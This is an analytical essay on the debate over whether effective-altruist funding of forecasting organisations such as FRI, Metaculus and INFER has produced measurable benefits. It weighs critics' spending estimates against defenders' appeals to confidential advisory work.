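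Replying to the sceptics on 29 February, Tereick agreed that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier. But he pointed out that forecasting with statistical models is already a large industry in finance, marketing and sport, and thought judgmental forecasting might be a harder problem that could still be solved. A company may not want to pay to work out the best methods if its competitors can then copy them for free. That is a reasonable case for philanthropy, although it supports funding research into methods more than funding a platform for years.

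He also noted that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending. He thought that if the programme looked like a success in five to ten years, hard thinking about its value to decision-makers would probably be a large part of the reason. The fund closed after about two years.

Eli Lifland, who was affiliated with Samotsvety and Sage, made the most detailed criticisms in an 8 March comment on Tereick's announcement. He criticised forecasting in Tetlock's style, in which many people each spend a little time on a question and have little reason to explain their answers in depth. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants. From what outsiders could see, Metaculus and INFER seemed to him underwhelming for their cost, and he was sceptical that they had enough private influence to justify it. He guessed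 that AI tournaments had significantly improved almost no important decisions.

Lifland also thought people in effective altruism overrated superforecasters. He guessed that 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time. Chess experts predict the best move better than good generalists do, but it is unclear whether long-range questions about AI are more like chess or geopolitics. He cited a review by Arb, a research firm, as debunking the popular claim that superforecasters without access to classified information had beaten intelligence experts. fp21 still reports that people with access to classified information did no better than outsiders, so officials may be hearing stronger claims about superforecasters than the evidence supports.

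He still supported some forecasting grants, especially for AI forecasting tools and for forecasts of specific AI dangers by people with technical expertise, a strong track record or ideally both. Three days later he said that he had probably overstated a few points and sounded too harsh about projects unrelated to AI. He had never claimed with much confidence that the programme should not exist.

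Ozzie Gooen, the founder of QURI, thought that forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Samotsvety had been valuable for decisions in effective altruism. Lifland replied that he would love this to be true and was open to changing his mind if someone produced a compelling analysis, but nobody in the exchange had one. Gooen then compared forecasting to accounting, which seldom leads to one large, visible decision but improves an organisation's direction. The analogy is weak because the harm from not keeping accounts soon becomes obvious, and nobody has reported harm to an organisation that stopped forecasting.

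### The claim of nearly $100 million

In his 2026 post, Abramovitch argued that the effective altruism movement had put "near $100M" into forecasting without any clear example of a forecast leading to a better decision. He had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and had made money on prediction markets, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting useful. He said funders had started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on. If they were taking risks in the hope of a few large successes, he argued, they should stop once those successes failed to appear. He thought they continued because forecasting was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

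His total is hard to reproduce. Open Philanthropy's $44 million, SFF's $4 million and the most the Future Fund could have given by mid-2022 add up to about $56 million. Including the research groups AI Impacts, the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI brings the total to $65 million. Another commenter said that Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, which is about $5.5 million more than the dated awards for that year. Even if none of that extra money is already included in the $44 million, the total rises to only about $71 million. These figures leave out the cost of the XPT and some smaller grants, but those would have to be very large to make up the difference.

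Some of Abramovitch's figures for individual organisations are also too high. The Swift Centre denied having received millions, and he replied that he had used totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and would correct the post. He also put Sage's grants in the millions, but the traceable ones total about $1 million. These errors don't undermine his argument, since $56 million is still a lot to spend without a demonstrable gain.

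A staff member of the Swift Centre agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money but said the problem was how funders had spent it. The staff member said most of it went to platforms and research, while helping institutions use forecasts "was just never funded". Grant records broadly support this. FRI, Metaculus and ARLIS received about four-fifths of Open Philanthropy's forecasting money, while the Swift Centre's grant for workshops with UK policymakers made up less than half a percent. But "never" is an overstatement, because the ARLIS money was also meant to serve policymakers. The Swift Centre would also benefit from a shift towards advisory work.

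The Founders Pledge staff member who investigated the grant to IISS sympathised with Abramovitch but thought it too early to judge. They saw little value in paying for more precision, since no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%. On this view, funders should pay for institutions that produce good forecasts, mainly because the work requires clearer thinking. INFER's partners valued the reasons at least as much as the numbers, which is consistent with this view. But if the main benefit is clearer thinking, an accurate forecast does not prove that the grant worked, and funders would have to measure whether the institution reasons better.

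The argument for allowing more time is stronger for the newer grantees. FRI had been running for just over three years, and IISS's programme is newer than that. Metaculus, however, opened in 2015 and received its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2019.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as forecasting. One commenter on Abramovitch's post asked why *AI 2027* should not count as a success, since it had clearly changed public discussion. Rosenberg argued that forecasts of AI timelines had shaped careers and public debate. Those effects are probably real, but a scenario written by a few specialists does little to justify the grants for tournaments and platforms. An assessment that counts the scenario as a benefit should also include its cost and consider whether it moved people in the right direction.

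### Confidential advice and public silence

Rosenberg's main defence is that outsiders cannot see FRI's most important work. For any single confidential project, a lack of public evidence of success is only weak evidence of failure. For example, if an adviser who changed a government's decision had a 20% chance of being able to say so publicly, silence would be 80% likely after successful advice and certain after unsuccessful advice. Silence about many projects is stronger evidence. If ten independent projects had all succeeded, the chance that none of the successes became public would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

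The same secrecy may cover all of FRI's projects, so they are not independent and the true figure is higher. The argument applies less to INFER, which published its forecasts and could describe its workshops. Officials may still have kept their decisions secret, but INFER had more chances to report a public success.

Rosenberg accepted a critic's point that saying a forecast informed a policy is not enough. He said FRI had mainly shared its case studies with its funders and asked them to assess the cases' value. Funders are better placed than the public to do this and have a reason not to waste money, but they may also want to believe that their earlier grants succeeded. An independent reviewer who signed a confidentiality agreement could examine the same cases and publish only a judgement. Vivalt suggested a similar approach, in which forecasting groups would pool what they knew about private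 projects and roughly estimate the benefits. She offered to describe her own projects privately to an outsider.

### Malaria nets or think tanks

In his post, Abramovitch compared forecasting with charities whose results people can count, such as those that free hens from cages or distribute malaria nets. Rosenberg preferred to compare FRI with think tanks and research groups such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. He also said most attempts to evaluate such groups had disappointed him.

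The right comparison depends on what else the money would have bought. Most of FRI's work is about AI, and Rosenberg agreed that funders should consider it alongside other AI projects. For a grant from Coefficient Giving's AI budget, the alternative is probably more policy research or safety testing. A comparison with malaria nets is fairer for a donor who can choose any cause. Comparing forecasters only with think tanks would set a low standard if nobody measures the think tanks' results either. Abramovitch's examples of visible results include AI legislation, which either a think tank or a forecasting group could plausibly claim to have influenced.

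Rosenberg argued that governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, so spending a small fraction of that on clearer beliefs seems reasonable. The forecasting fund's $15.9 million in 2025 was at most 1.6% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed that year. If forecasts moved $32 million of grants to uses that were 50% better, the gain would about equal the fund's cost. That is a modest target, but nobody has published evidence that forecasts had this effect. The closest example in the discussion of Abramovitch's post was Open Philanthropy's research into how hard it would be to make cheap cultured meat. One commenter thought it had plausibly improved the use of millions of dollars, since campaigns against cages were a good alternative. Another doubted that the research had moved opinion in the right direction.

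Forecasting exercises that take little work need to produce less benefit to be worthwhile. An organiser of AI Digest's yearly survey of AI forecasts spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that helpers had spent another 20 to 60 hours in total. The survey is meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and to identify accurate forecasters, rather than to inform important decisions directly. The organiser still considered the decision to run it again borderline.
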